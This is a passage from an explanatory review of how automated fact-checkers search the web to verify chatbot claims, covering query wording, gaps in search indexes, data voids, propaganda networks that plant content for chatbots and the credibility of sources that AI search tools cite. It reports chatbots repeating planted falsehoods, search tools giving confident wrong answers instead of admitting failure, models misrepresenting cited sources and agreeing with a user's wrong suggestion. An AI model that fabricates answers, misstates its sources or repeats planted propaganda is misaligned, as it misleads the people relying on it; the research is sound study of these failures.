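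In most of the experiments, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality sources. Part of the effect may therefore be that people who look for a story tend to find it repeated. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching online.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed 765 queries that people in the fifth experiment wrote about false or misleading articles. Of these, 411 came from people who then correctly rejected the article and 354 from people who believed it. Those who believed it wrote queries that shared many words with the headline, and the overlap stayed high from one query to the next. Among those who rejected it, the overlap started lower and fell. They also wrote more queries, an average of 1.82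 compared with 1.53 for those who believed the article.

The sites in the results also had higher average ratings when people judged correctly (87.3) than when they did not (82.9). The ratings, out of 100, came from journalists at the company NewsGuard, and only about 30% of the pages had one. Nobody assigned queries at random, so people who already doubted an article may have searched in their own words because they doubted it.

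Elsweiler and colleagues then had a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, write queries about the 17 false or misleading articles. They gave the model the headline alone, the headline and first paragraph, or the whole article. It wrote up to five queries, using the previous results to choose the next one.

| What the model saw | Average source rating for the first query |
|---|---|
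| Headline | 94.6 |
| Headline and first paragraph | 95.3 |
| Whole article | 94.1 |

Only the difference between the last two rows was statistically significant, at just over one point. By the fifth query, all the versions scored between 95.2 and 95.8. The ratings were far higher than in the experiment with people, but the articles were more than two years old by the time of the simulation. Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that many unreliable pages had disappeared or dropped in the rankings, so the simulation doesn't show that models write better queries than people.

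The better versions shared fewer words with the headline, even though the model was given less of the article besides the headline. A model shown a headline does not necessarily copy it. When given the whole article, the model took more of its query from the text.

A final experiment tested search tips on 200 people. Tips such as "use your own words" did not significantly improve the ratings of the sites that people found. The most promising tip was to read all the results before writing another query. Of the people who saw that tip, 78% identified the false article, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. The groups were small, and Elsweiler and colleagues did not test this difference for significance.

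### What carries over to automated checkers

An automated checker that pastes a claim into a search engine may find the same pages as a person who pastes in a headline, because the engine matches words the same way for both. If a chatbot has taken the phrase "engineered famine" from an unreliable site, a query that keeps the phrase could lead back to that site.

The size of the effect does not carry over to checking a chatbot's claims. Aslett and colleagues chose popular articles, often from publishers that copy one another's stories. If a chatbot invents a date for Pellow's library, other websites are unlikely to repeat it, so a search would more often find nothing than find false support. The experiments also measured what people believed, which depended on their politics and search skills as well as on the search results. An automated checker can also run ten queries where a person might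 get bored and stop sooner.

Models can search in a one-sided way. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about invented people and events, each with a small collection of documents to search. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" A model checking a claim is in a similar position, because the claim already contains a possible answer.

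With the wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna was 55.5 percentage points less likely to find any document supporting the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable effect. Luna often put the suggested name in its query, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. Xiao and Yu therefore cannot tell how much of the effect came from Luna searching for confirmation and how much came from the name alone. A search engine that matches meaning might reduce the second effect.

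### Repairing the query

The first fix is to make the claim self-contained before searching. *TriQua (2026)* has a model read the claim alone and look for words that refer to something outside it, such as "he" or "the study". "The Moon" doesn't count because everyone knows which moon it means.

Automatically replacing pronouns has mixed results. *Enoki (2026)*, a system for finding false or unsupported statements in model-written text, tested it on six sets of examples. Scores rose by up to 3 points on four sets and fell slightly on two. A tool that replaces "he" with the wrong name produces a claim that looks complete but is about someone else. Pronouns are also only part of the problem. In the podcast example, John Smith's name is already there, but the podcast is missing.

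The second repair is to ask a neutral question. "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?", an example in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE (2025)*, assumes that they came from China. A search for "Where did fortune cookies originate?" could also return pages about California. In the Pellow case, a search for who designed the bandstand could find a council record naming somebody else, which a search for "Pellow bandstand" might miss.

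When a claim is true, a neutrally worded question can produce less accurate answers than one that assumes the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence (2025)* tested health questions that assumed the right answer, assumed the wrong one or assumed neither. Models did best when the question assumed the right answer and worst when it assumed the wrong one, with neutral questions in between. A checker doesn't know in advance which claims are true, and its main purpose is to catch false ones, so neutral wording is usually still the better choice.

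A checker can also look for evidence against the claim. Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading answer before giving a final one. This helped both GPT-5.6 models and raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points. But MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened more of the documents that supported the right answer. An instruction like this needs testing on the model that will use it.

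Some methods add words to the query instead of removing them. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation (2026)* describes two: one asks a model for extra search terms, and the other, Query2Doc, adds a short passage written as if it answered the query. Extra terms can help a search for "IBS" find pages that use only the full name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, such additions find more relevant pages but can also bring in noise. For a checker, adding aliases and spelled-out abbreviations is fairly safe, but adding an invented answer is riskier because the model that writes it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the claim.

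When a query contains too many conditions, a checker can split the claim into sub-questions. For Pellow's partnership, the checker could ask who his partners were, whether a surveyor called Henry Moore worked near Tarrant Cross, and when the practice began. One page is enough to answer each question, and each answer can improve the next query. The judge must still check that Pellow and Moore were partners.

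Iterative search, as in FIRE, does this in steps, using each set of results to decide what to search for next. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations (2026)* recorded 491 responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which made an average of 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds of searching. Its queries became more specific in later rounds. The model used more than one round for 88% of requests that asked it to combine information from several sources, but for only 11% of simple factual lookups, the requests most like checking a claim.

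The study doesn't show that the extra rounds found better pages, and Kale found that a second search rarely succeeded when the first had failed. A second query is more likely to find the evidence if it targets a specific gap, such as Moore's profession, than if it paraphrases the first. The gains that Wang and colleagues got from a better-aimed second search are consistent with this.

The last repair is to rewrite the evidence instead of the query. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, built a collection called PrimeFacts from 13,106 articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They took 49,718 sentences that linked to sources and had language models rewrite each one so that it made sense on its own. For instance, "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". They then searched the whole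 collection by keyword, using each article's original claim as the query.

Recall at 10 is the share of the relevant sentences that appear in the first ten results. It was 0.21 with the original sentences and 0.36 after Llama 3.3 70B rewrote them, although the queries had not changed. When five other models did the rewriting, it was between 0.23 and 0.35. Llama 3.3's score for judging claims as true or false from the evidence for each one also rose, from 0.68 to 0.74 out of 1.

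The gain in recall may be somewhat inflated. The claim was the search query, and the models saw it while they rewrote the sentences, so they could have copied words from it. A checker also cannot rewrite web pages before searching for them. But a checker that downloads pages and cuts them into passages, as FaStfact does, could rewrite the passages before choosing which to show the judge. That would help with a page that names Pellow once and then calls him "he" for ten paragraphs, if the first search had found the page.

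## True facts that the search index does not hold

Even a perfect query cannot find a fact that appears on no page in the index, such as Arthur Pellow's apprenticeship. A careful judge can only rate such a claim *insufficient*, the same rating it would give a fabricated claim that nobody had written about.

Coverage is the share of true claims for which the index holds a supporting page. It depends on the search tool as well as on the web. A tool can miss a fact for at least seven reasons, shown here with more invented examples.

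| Reason | Example | What might find the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody published it online | Pellow's apprenticeship, in a paper register | A visit to the archive |
| The page is online but not in the index | A scanned parish newsletter that no other page links to | Knowing the newsletter's address |
| The page is behind a paywall or closed to crawlers | A 1934 newspaper report on the library's opening | A subscription |
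| The page is in another language | An obituary in a Dutch architecture journal | A query in Dutch |
| The fact is inside a database or a scientific PDF | The building's cost, in a council database | A search of the database itself |
| Somebody deleted the page | The website of a museum that has closed | A web archive |
| The fact is too recent | Last night's vote to close the library | The same search a few days later |

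No online search can find what is in the paper register. In most of the other cases, the fact is online, and a checker with a different tool, a subscription or a second language could find it.

### Closed, deleted and recent pages

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for an index. A site's owner can ask them to stay away in a file called robots.txt, although compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on reputable and misinformation news sites, using credibility ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites had done so. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and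 the misinformation sites fewer than one.

A site can turn away AI crawlers and still admit Google's, so these figures do not measure how many pages are missing from an ordinary search engine. A checker might then receive a snippet from Google but fail to open the page, while one that relies on an AI company's own index might not find the page at all. Some sites go further and refuse to send pages to any program that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Both of the Anthropic crawlers tested were refused by 16.9% of the reputable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites. Where crawlers respect these rules, the pages left open to them include a larger share of unreliable ones.

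Search tools can sometimes find an article's contents even when its publisher blocks crawlers. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports. It gave each tool extracts from 200 articles by 20 publishers, some of which blocked crawlers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Several tools seemed to have read sites whose owners had asked them not to. Tools also cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A checker could find a blocked newspaper's report through such a copy, but would then depend on whoever had copied it.

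The researchers chose extracts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. Google's index therefore held every article, and a tool that failed to identify one had a narrower index or searched it badly. The tools tended to give a wrong or speculative answer instead of reporting failure. A judge that did this would give a firm verdict when it should have returned *insufficient*.

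In the robots.txt study, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also found that the homepages of about 2% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites on their lists no longer worked, which gives a rough idea of how many sites disappear. Individual pages also vanish from sites that are still running, so the share of lost pages is probably higher. Web archives keep copies of many deleted pages, but a checker that uses only a search engine is unlikely to find them.

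An index can also be out of date. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original FActScore program looks facts up in a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. A checker using that copy cannot support claims about later events, however widely they have been covered. A live search engine has a much shorter delay, but the delay still matters for claims about the past few hours or days.

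Xie and Ni (2026) argue in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* that a claim may have support in one search engine and none in another, because engines differ in what they index, how often they update and which sources they rank first. Their checker, which corrects news summaries, therefore takes evidence from the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. The software behind LLMpedia, the encyclopedia written by language models, can use any of four search services, depending on which are available. Saeed and Razniewski mainly used Valyu. Somebody who repeated their check without access to Valyu would search a different index, and some verdicts would probably change even if the web had not.

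### Facts in databases and scientific papers

Many facts are online in a form that a web search rarely reaches. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, lists 426,449 rivers. Braslavski and colleagues found that 40,914 of them have an English Wikipedia article, and only 17,783 have one that Wikipedia's editors do not class as a stub (an article that is too short and incomplete). A checker that reads only Wikipedia could find a reasonably full article for about 4% of these rivers. It could also query Wikidata, but Wikidata contains mistakes. In September 2025, it gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156 miles.

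Scientific evidence is often in the full text, tables or figures of a paper, but checkers for scientific claims mostly search abstracts. Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025) note in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* that the largest dataset for testing such checkers, SciFact-Open, contains 500,000 abstracts. PubMed lists more than 37 million biomedical publications. Most claims in SciFact-Open have one relevant abstract or none. The claim that genes partly determine obesity has 24 relevant abstracts, while the claim that the protein LRBA controls the expression of another protein, CTLA-4, has none. A PubMed search for LRBA returns about 270 entries, so researchers have studied the protein.

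Enlarging the index improves coverage but makes the right page harder to find. SciFact-Open is an expanded version of a collection of about 5,000 abstracts. Deng and colleagues report that every checker that had done well on the smaller collection scored at least 15 points lower, out of 100, on SciFact-Open.

### Languages and regions

A checker that searches in one language can miss facts that are well documented in another. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect by changing only the evidence. A model rechecked biographies that people had already checked against English Wikipedia, using either the English articles or articles from eight other Wikipedias translated into English. With the English articles, the model's scores were on average almost the same as the human ones. They were less accurate with French, Spanish and German articles, and even less accurate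 with Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali ones. The error grew as the articles got shorter.

When Shafayat and colleagues merged the articles from all eight languages, the error fell nearly to zero. Most of the missing information was therefore on Wikipedia in another language. The test treats English Wikipedia articles as correct, so it cannot detect information missing from them. This limitation would matter most for subjects such as local politicians, many of whom have no English article.

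Wikipedia provides much more evidence for facts in some languages than in others. *FactNet* (2026) collects this evidence from Wikipedia in 316 languages and groups the languages by the number of articles they had in November 2025. The 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles supplied 84.3% of the evidence. The 151 languages with fewer than 10,000 articles, nearly half of the languages covered, supplied 2.9%.

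Claims in a language with less evidence can score low for several reasons. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write about rivers in English and Chinese and checked the claims against the Wikipedia article in the same language. The checker found support for 55% of the English claims and 38% of the Chinese ones. Some of this gap came from the checker. When they translated English claims and evidence into Chinese, the checker found support for 54% of the claims, whereas people had found support for 62% of the English originals.

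They then added more pages from Chinese Wikipedia to the evidence, and the share of supported river claims fell from 38% to 20%. The judge was given only the five highest-ranked paragraphs for each claim, so irrelevant paragraphs from the new pages probably pushed out useful ones. In English, adding pages lowered support for claims about the best-known rivers from 74% to 66% but raised it for claims about obscure rivers from 50% to 53%.

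Regional gaps also appear within English. Saeed and Razniewski had the model DeepSeek-V3 write articles on the US civil rights movement and on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia had articles on 83% of the subjects the model chose for civil rights and 70% of those it chose for colonisation. Where Wikipedia had an article, 17% of the civil rights claims and 25% of the colonisation claims remained unsettled. The share of contradicted claims was 2.3% for both topics.

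Other regional comparisons are less clear. GPT-5's English claims about African rivers had more support (55%) than its claims about European ones (45%). Braslavski and colleagues excluded rivers with very short articles, so these figures cover only fairly well-documented rivers.

One possible remedy is to translate the claim into English before searching, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tests on claims from eight European languages. This can help only if an English page contains the fact. Another is to search in several languages, as the checker *PASS-FC* (2025) does. Its paper tests this on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims whose stored web pages omit some that its annotators cited. None of the foreign-language snippets closely matched the benchmark's English reference evidence, even though the queries were nearly the same.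 The searches found different pages, but a different page may state the same fact in other words or not help at all.

Matching a query in one language to a page in another is also difficult. *AfrIFact* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, on this task in ten African languages. Even the best models were poor at finding documents across languages, and health documents were harder to find than news or articles about culture.

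### A million articles written from memory

LLMpedia is the largest attempt to measure how coverage changes as subjects become more obscure. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia without searching, starting with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each article linked to other subjects. The program removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", then had the model write about the rest. It produced 1,008,947 articles, most on subjects four or five links away from Bush.

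Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and judged them against the Wikipedia article on the same subject. In a separate check, it judged them against other websites. The program searched for the subject's name, kept sites that passed a quality threshold and gave the model up to three pages. Saeed and Razniewski had rated 133 sites individually, but sites they had not rated also passed if their addresses ended in .edu, .gov or .org. The program rejected paywalled pages and pages that needed JavaScript to display their text, though it could use a search snippet when a site blocked it.

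In a random sample of 1,000 subjects from the whole encyclopedia, 567 had Wikipedia articles. Additional samples contained 200 subjects at each distance from two to six links, and ten subjects one link away.

| Subjects | Evidence | Sampled | With usable evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link from Bush | Wikipedia | 10 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
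| 2 links | Wikipedia | 200 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 links | Wikipedia | 200 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 links | Wikipedia | 200 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 links | Wikipedia | 200 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 links | Wikipedia | 200 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample | Other websites | 1,000 | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
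| Random sample, not on Wikipedia | Other websites | 433 | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The last three columns are averages over the articles for which the program found usable evidence.

The share of claims supported falls steadily with distance, while the share contradicted never exceeds 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the missing support is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". They think GPT-5-mini has learned many obscure facts that the evidence cannot confirm. They point out that of the claims Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, it supported at least 96% at every distance.

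### Are the unsettled claims true?

The low rate of contradictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because few pages could contradict an obscure claim. A page would contradict the claim that Pellow designed the bandstand only if it named a different designer. A list of his buildings that left out the bandstand would not count, because Saeed and Razniewski told the judge never to treat an omission as a contradiction. This rule is sensible because it keeps the judge from rejecting many true claims, but it also means that most invented details about obscure subjects will be rated *insufficient*.

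The results at six links are consistent with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose that Wikipedia supports 56 of 100 claims, all of them true, contradicts one false claim, and leaves 43 unsettled. If 98 of the 100 claims are true, one of the unsettled claims is false, but if only 80 are true, 19 of the unsettled claims are false.

Missing articles cannot explain the rise in unsettled claims from 4% to 43%, because every subject included in those figures had a Wikipedia article. The articles on distant subjects may be shorter, which would leave more true details without support. Braslavski and colleagues found that many rare subjects have articles of only one or two sentences. But the model may also invent more when it has learned less about a subject. In the random sample, 122 subjects had neither a Wikipedia article nor a usable web page, so the program checked none of the claims about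 them. Some of these subjects may be real but poorly documented, and the model may have made up others.

A comparison between models suggests that gaps in the index are not the only reason claims go unsettled. Saeed and Razniewski checked 1,000 subjects that GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had all written about, so the same Wikipedia articles were available for each model. The checker found support for 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. Of the 9.5-point gap between GPT-5-mini and Llama, only about 3 points come from contradicted claims, and the rest comes from unsettled ones. Llama may have included more obscure details or invented more of them.

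The share of unsettled claims can also depend on how a model writes. In a smaller test, it fell from 6.0% to 3.4% when GPT-5-mini listed facts it was highly confident about for each subject before writing the article. Wikipedia had not changed, so again the model may have made up less or kept to better-known facts.

Some claims go unsettled because the search was limited. Saeed and Razniewski repeated their check on 1,000 of the most heavily edited subjects on Wikipedia. Wikipedia left 13.3% of GPT-5-mini's claims about these subjects unsettled, and other websites left 23.0% unsettled. The rate for other websites was more than half the 42.8% found in the random sample, even though these subjects have plenty of coverage. Wikipedia also left three of the ten claims about Vannevar Bush unsettled. The web surely contains more about famous subjects than the judge could read in three pages found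 by name.

A human annotator reviewed 33 of the *insufficient* verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 31. The annotator saw only the evidence that the judge had used, so their agreement shows only that this evidence was too little to decide whether the claims were true.

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) checked whether unsupported claims were actually wrong. They collected 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things that users had mentioned to chatbots, and used Google to find pages about each. For 52% of the names, the evidence included no Wikipedia page. All eight models in one comparison, including two that could search the web, wrote fewer error-free descriptions of these subjects than of subjects with a Wikipedia page.

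Zhao and colleagues then reviewed every claim the checker had marked unsupported in three models' descriptions of 50 subjects. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of these claims were correct. The search had missed the evidence for some, and the judge had misread it for others. If the same proportion held for LLMpedia, most of the unsettled claims would be false.

However, there are several reasons not to apply that proportion to LLMpedia. The models were older, and the checker put contradicted claims in the same category as claims with too little evidence. Zhao and colleagues also removed every subject for which they found no usable page, and the remaining subjects had about six pages each. The claims counted as mistakes may include true ones for which the reviewers found no evidence either.

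River lengths can be checked without finding a web page. Braslavski and colleagues compared the lengths in three models' English descriptions with those recorded in Wikidata. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the recorded length.

| Model | Best-known rivers | Less-known rivers | Obscure rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.5% | 21.5% | 80.2% |
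| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 16.9% |

Every river in the comparison had a recorded length, so poor coverage cannot explain the errors. The two small models gave much less accurate lengths for obscure rivers than for better-known ones. This is partly because obscure rivers tend to be shorter, so the same error in kilometres is a larger percentage, but the errors in kilometres were also larger.

GPT-5's errors grew much less than Qwen's, even though support for its river claims fell from 74% for the best-known rivers to 50% for the obscure ones. That is some evidence for Saeed and Razniewski's reading, at least for strong models. GPT-5 may also have left out lengths it was unsure of, since the comparison includes 420 obscure rivers for GPT-5 and 507 for Qwen. GPT-5-mini, which wrote LLMpedia, is smaller and had to write a whole article on every subject. A direct test would have people look for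 evidence on a random sample of LLMpedia's unsettled claims, searching archives, databases and sources in other languages as well as the web.

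## Unreliable pages accepted as evidence

Sometimes the index holds a page that states the claim but is wrong, like the travel site that credits Arthur Pellow with the bandstand at Tarrant Cross. With an *insufficient* verdict, readers can at least see that a claim is unsettled, but false support gives them no such warning and raises the text's score.

### How a false claim gains support

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* that earlier methods for checking claims, including FActScore and VERIFY, typically treat all sources as equally reliable or ignore their quality.

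Search tools rank pages largely by how well they match the query, which can favour the wrong page. The travel site puts "Pellow", "designed" and "bandstand" in one sentence. Suppose the council minutes identify the real designer only through the phrase "Mr Hargreave's plans for the recreation ground". A search for the claim would rank the travel site far above the minutes, and a judge that reads only the top five passages might never see the minutes.

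Repetition then makes the story look better supported than it is, because a judge that counts agreeing pages cannot distinguish independent research from copying. Suppose a writer who covers the bandstand would credit Pellow with probability 0.8 if he had designed it and 0.2 if he had not. One such page multiplies the odds that he designed it by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Four writers who had each researched the question independently would multiply the odds by 4⁴ = 256. If three of the four had copied the first, the factor would still be 4. Starting from even odds, the probability that Pellow designed the bandstand would be 99.6% with four independent writers, but 80% with one writer and three copies.

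### Data voids

A search is most likely to turn up false support for a claim where reliable writers have published little. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries that people on social media had told others to search for, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. At the time, Google could show a banner warning that the results might not contain reliable information. The banner appeared for 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, although the average quality of the results had barely changed.

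Robertson and colleagues also trained a model to recognise results like those with the banner. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. One query about "vril lizards" led mostly to sites promoting a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards. A chatbot's claims would seldom contain such phrases, so the share for ordinary claims may be lower. However, most of the queries were in English, and voids may be more common in other languages.

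A subject can also fall into a void for a few days or weeks. Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data*, compared the supply of information about Covid-19 vaccines with the demand for it in six European countries. They measured supply by posts and news articles, and demand by Wikipedia visits and Google searches. For each day *t*, they divided supply *s* and demand *d* by their averages over the whole period and took the difference:

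δₜ = sₜ / mean(s) − dₜ / mean(d)

They called a day a void when δ was unusually far below zero. This definition depends on the balance between material and demand, so a void can occur even when plenty of material exists, if demand has risen faster. The longest voids lasted 29 days.

Sites with a perfect credibility score from NewsGuard accounted for a smaller share of rated posts during voids than at normal times, falling from 33.7% to 20.8% on Facebook and from 31.6% to 23.9% on Twitter. The share of the least credible sites rose from 22.5% to 27.3% on Twitter but only from 5.5% to 6.1% on Facebook, where most of the lost share went to sites that NewsGuard still considers generally credible. Scalco and colleagues do not show that voids cause misinformation, since a shock such as the suspension of a vaccine could produce both.

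### Planted propaganda

Propagandists can fill a void on purpose. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard argues that the network is aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, and reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

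*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) disputes this explanation. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin falsehoods to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the falsehood. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot, and 4 of these used the links to support a false claim.

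Of the 34 answers, 14 came from prompts taken from NewsGuard's report and 20 from prompts modelled on very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the prompts about widely debunked falsehoods. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were responding to data voids, not to successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, choosing obscure ones, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it gives researchers newer falsehoods and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to run a similar test, but not to repeat the original one.

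The two explanations are compatible. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that propaganda does best on obscure subjects and that the chatbot study therefore does not contradict NewsGuard's broader finding. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids deliberately. A propagandist who wanted a page to rank highly would choose a subject with little coverage, or invent an event that nobody else could have covered. Both explanations therefore predict that Pravda links will cluster on prompts about obscure subjects. The chatbot study is better evidence against the stronger theory that mass publishing has changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects.

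In August 2025, for example, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The quotation was invented, but six of the ten repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. In the full audit, chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. They refused no questions, compared with 31% a year earlier, when web search was less common among them.

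The language of the search matters too. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods in July 2026. With typical user prompts, the tools repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems behind the answers. A checker that searches in a second language to improve coverage may therefore also find more propaganda.

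### Copies and machine-written pages

A planted story is harder to recognise once other sites have copied it, and excluding the original site would not remove the copies. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 pass through so many layers of websites that they eventually reach ordinary search results.

Copying can also become circular. Suppose an online encyclopedia cites the travel site for Pellow's bandstand, and the travel site later cites the encyclopedia as its source. Each page now has a reference but no evidence. A judge that reads only snippets would see two publishers in agreement.

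Language models make such pages cheap to produce. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard had identified 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages by 2024, many with names similar to those of real newspapers. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. Full Fact chooses what it checks, so this figure does not show how much of the web is machine-written.

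When a search tool indexes such pages, a checker can use model-written text to confirm a model's error. A chatbot invents the bandstand story, a travel site publishes the answer, and a search tool indexes the page. When another chatbot makes the same claim, the checker finds the page and marks the claim *supported*. This can happen even if the second chatbot never read the page, because models trained on similar text may make the same wrong guess. If a search tool indexed the million articles that GPT-5-mini wrote for LLMpedia, a checker could use them to confirm GPT-5-mini's own mistakes. If a developer then used the checker's score as a reward, training would reinforce those mistakes.

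Ignoring pages published after a certain date would break some of these loops, but it would also discard the evidence for recent events. Tracing a story to its earliest source is a better way to test whether pages are independent, though it takes more searches and fails when the earliest page has disappeared.

### What AI search tools cite

Chatbots that search the web rarely cite sites with a record of publishing falsehoods. In late 2025, Vykopal and colleagues tested four chat assistants on 100 claims from fact-checking articles, wording each claim in six ways. They rated the cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check and their own categories, and excluded unrated sites.

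| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The figures in the last column are much higher than those in the column before it because each chat contains many citations. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so a small share of bad ones affected roughly one chat in seven. For the claims about the war in Ukraine, Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 disinformation sources across the assistants, three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

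GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 chats. In those chats, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. Because the model selected the mode itself, the questions may also have differed between the two groups of chats.

These results probably overstate how well search works for checking a chatbot's claims. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim in the test, and about 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 chats cited at least one fact-checking site. Someone searching for Pellow's bandstand would find no fact-checking article about it.

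Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition in *Verified Misguidance* and found far more problems. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten models that search the web. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 27.1% came from a type of source they considered unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Blogs, social media and company websites supplied half of all citations, and official institutions and research about a quarter.

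This figure is not comparable with the 0.7% to 2.3% of non-credible sources in the other study, because an unsuitable source is not necessarily wrong. It is also probably too low, since Seo and colleagues could not download many forum pages, which are among the sources most likely to be unsuitable.

Choosing better sources did not guarantee that a model represented them accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% misrepresented the source's content. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

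Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared relevance with authority in *SourceBench*. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems gave in response to 100 questions, and had a language model score each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The overall score, out of 100, gives more weight to relevance, accuracy and neutrality than to the other five.

| System | Relevance | Authority of the site | Overall |
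|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

Gensee's sources were the most relevant of any system's but below average in authority. GPT-5 had the most authoritative sources, with middling relevance. Its sources also overlapped least with Google's results, which suggests that it does more than pass on the top links. A simple checker sends one query to a tool like Google or Tavily, so its own model must do any further selection.

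The scoring model was calibrated on only 45 pages graded by two students. One of the researchers works for the company behind Gensee, which came third overall. GPT-5's lead in authority is probably too large for either of these to explain.

### Tests on known falsehoods

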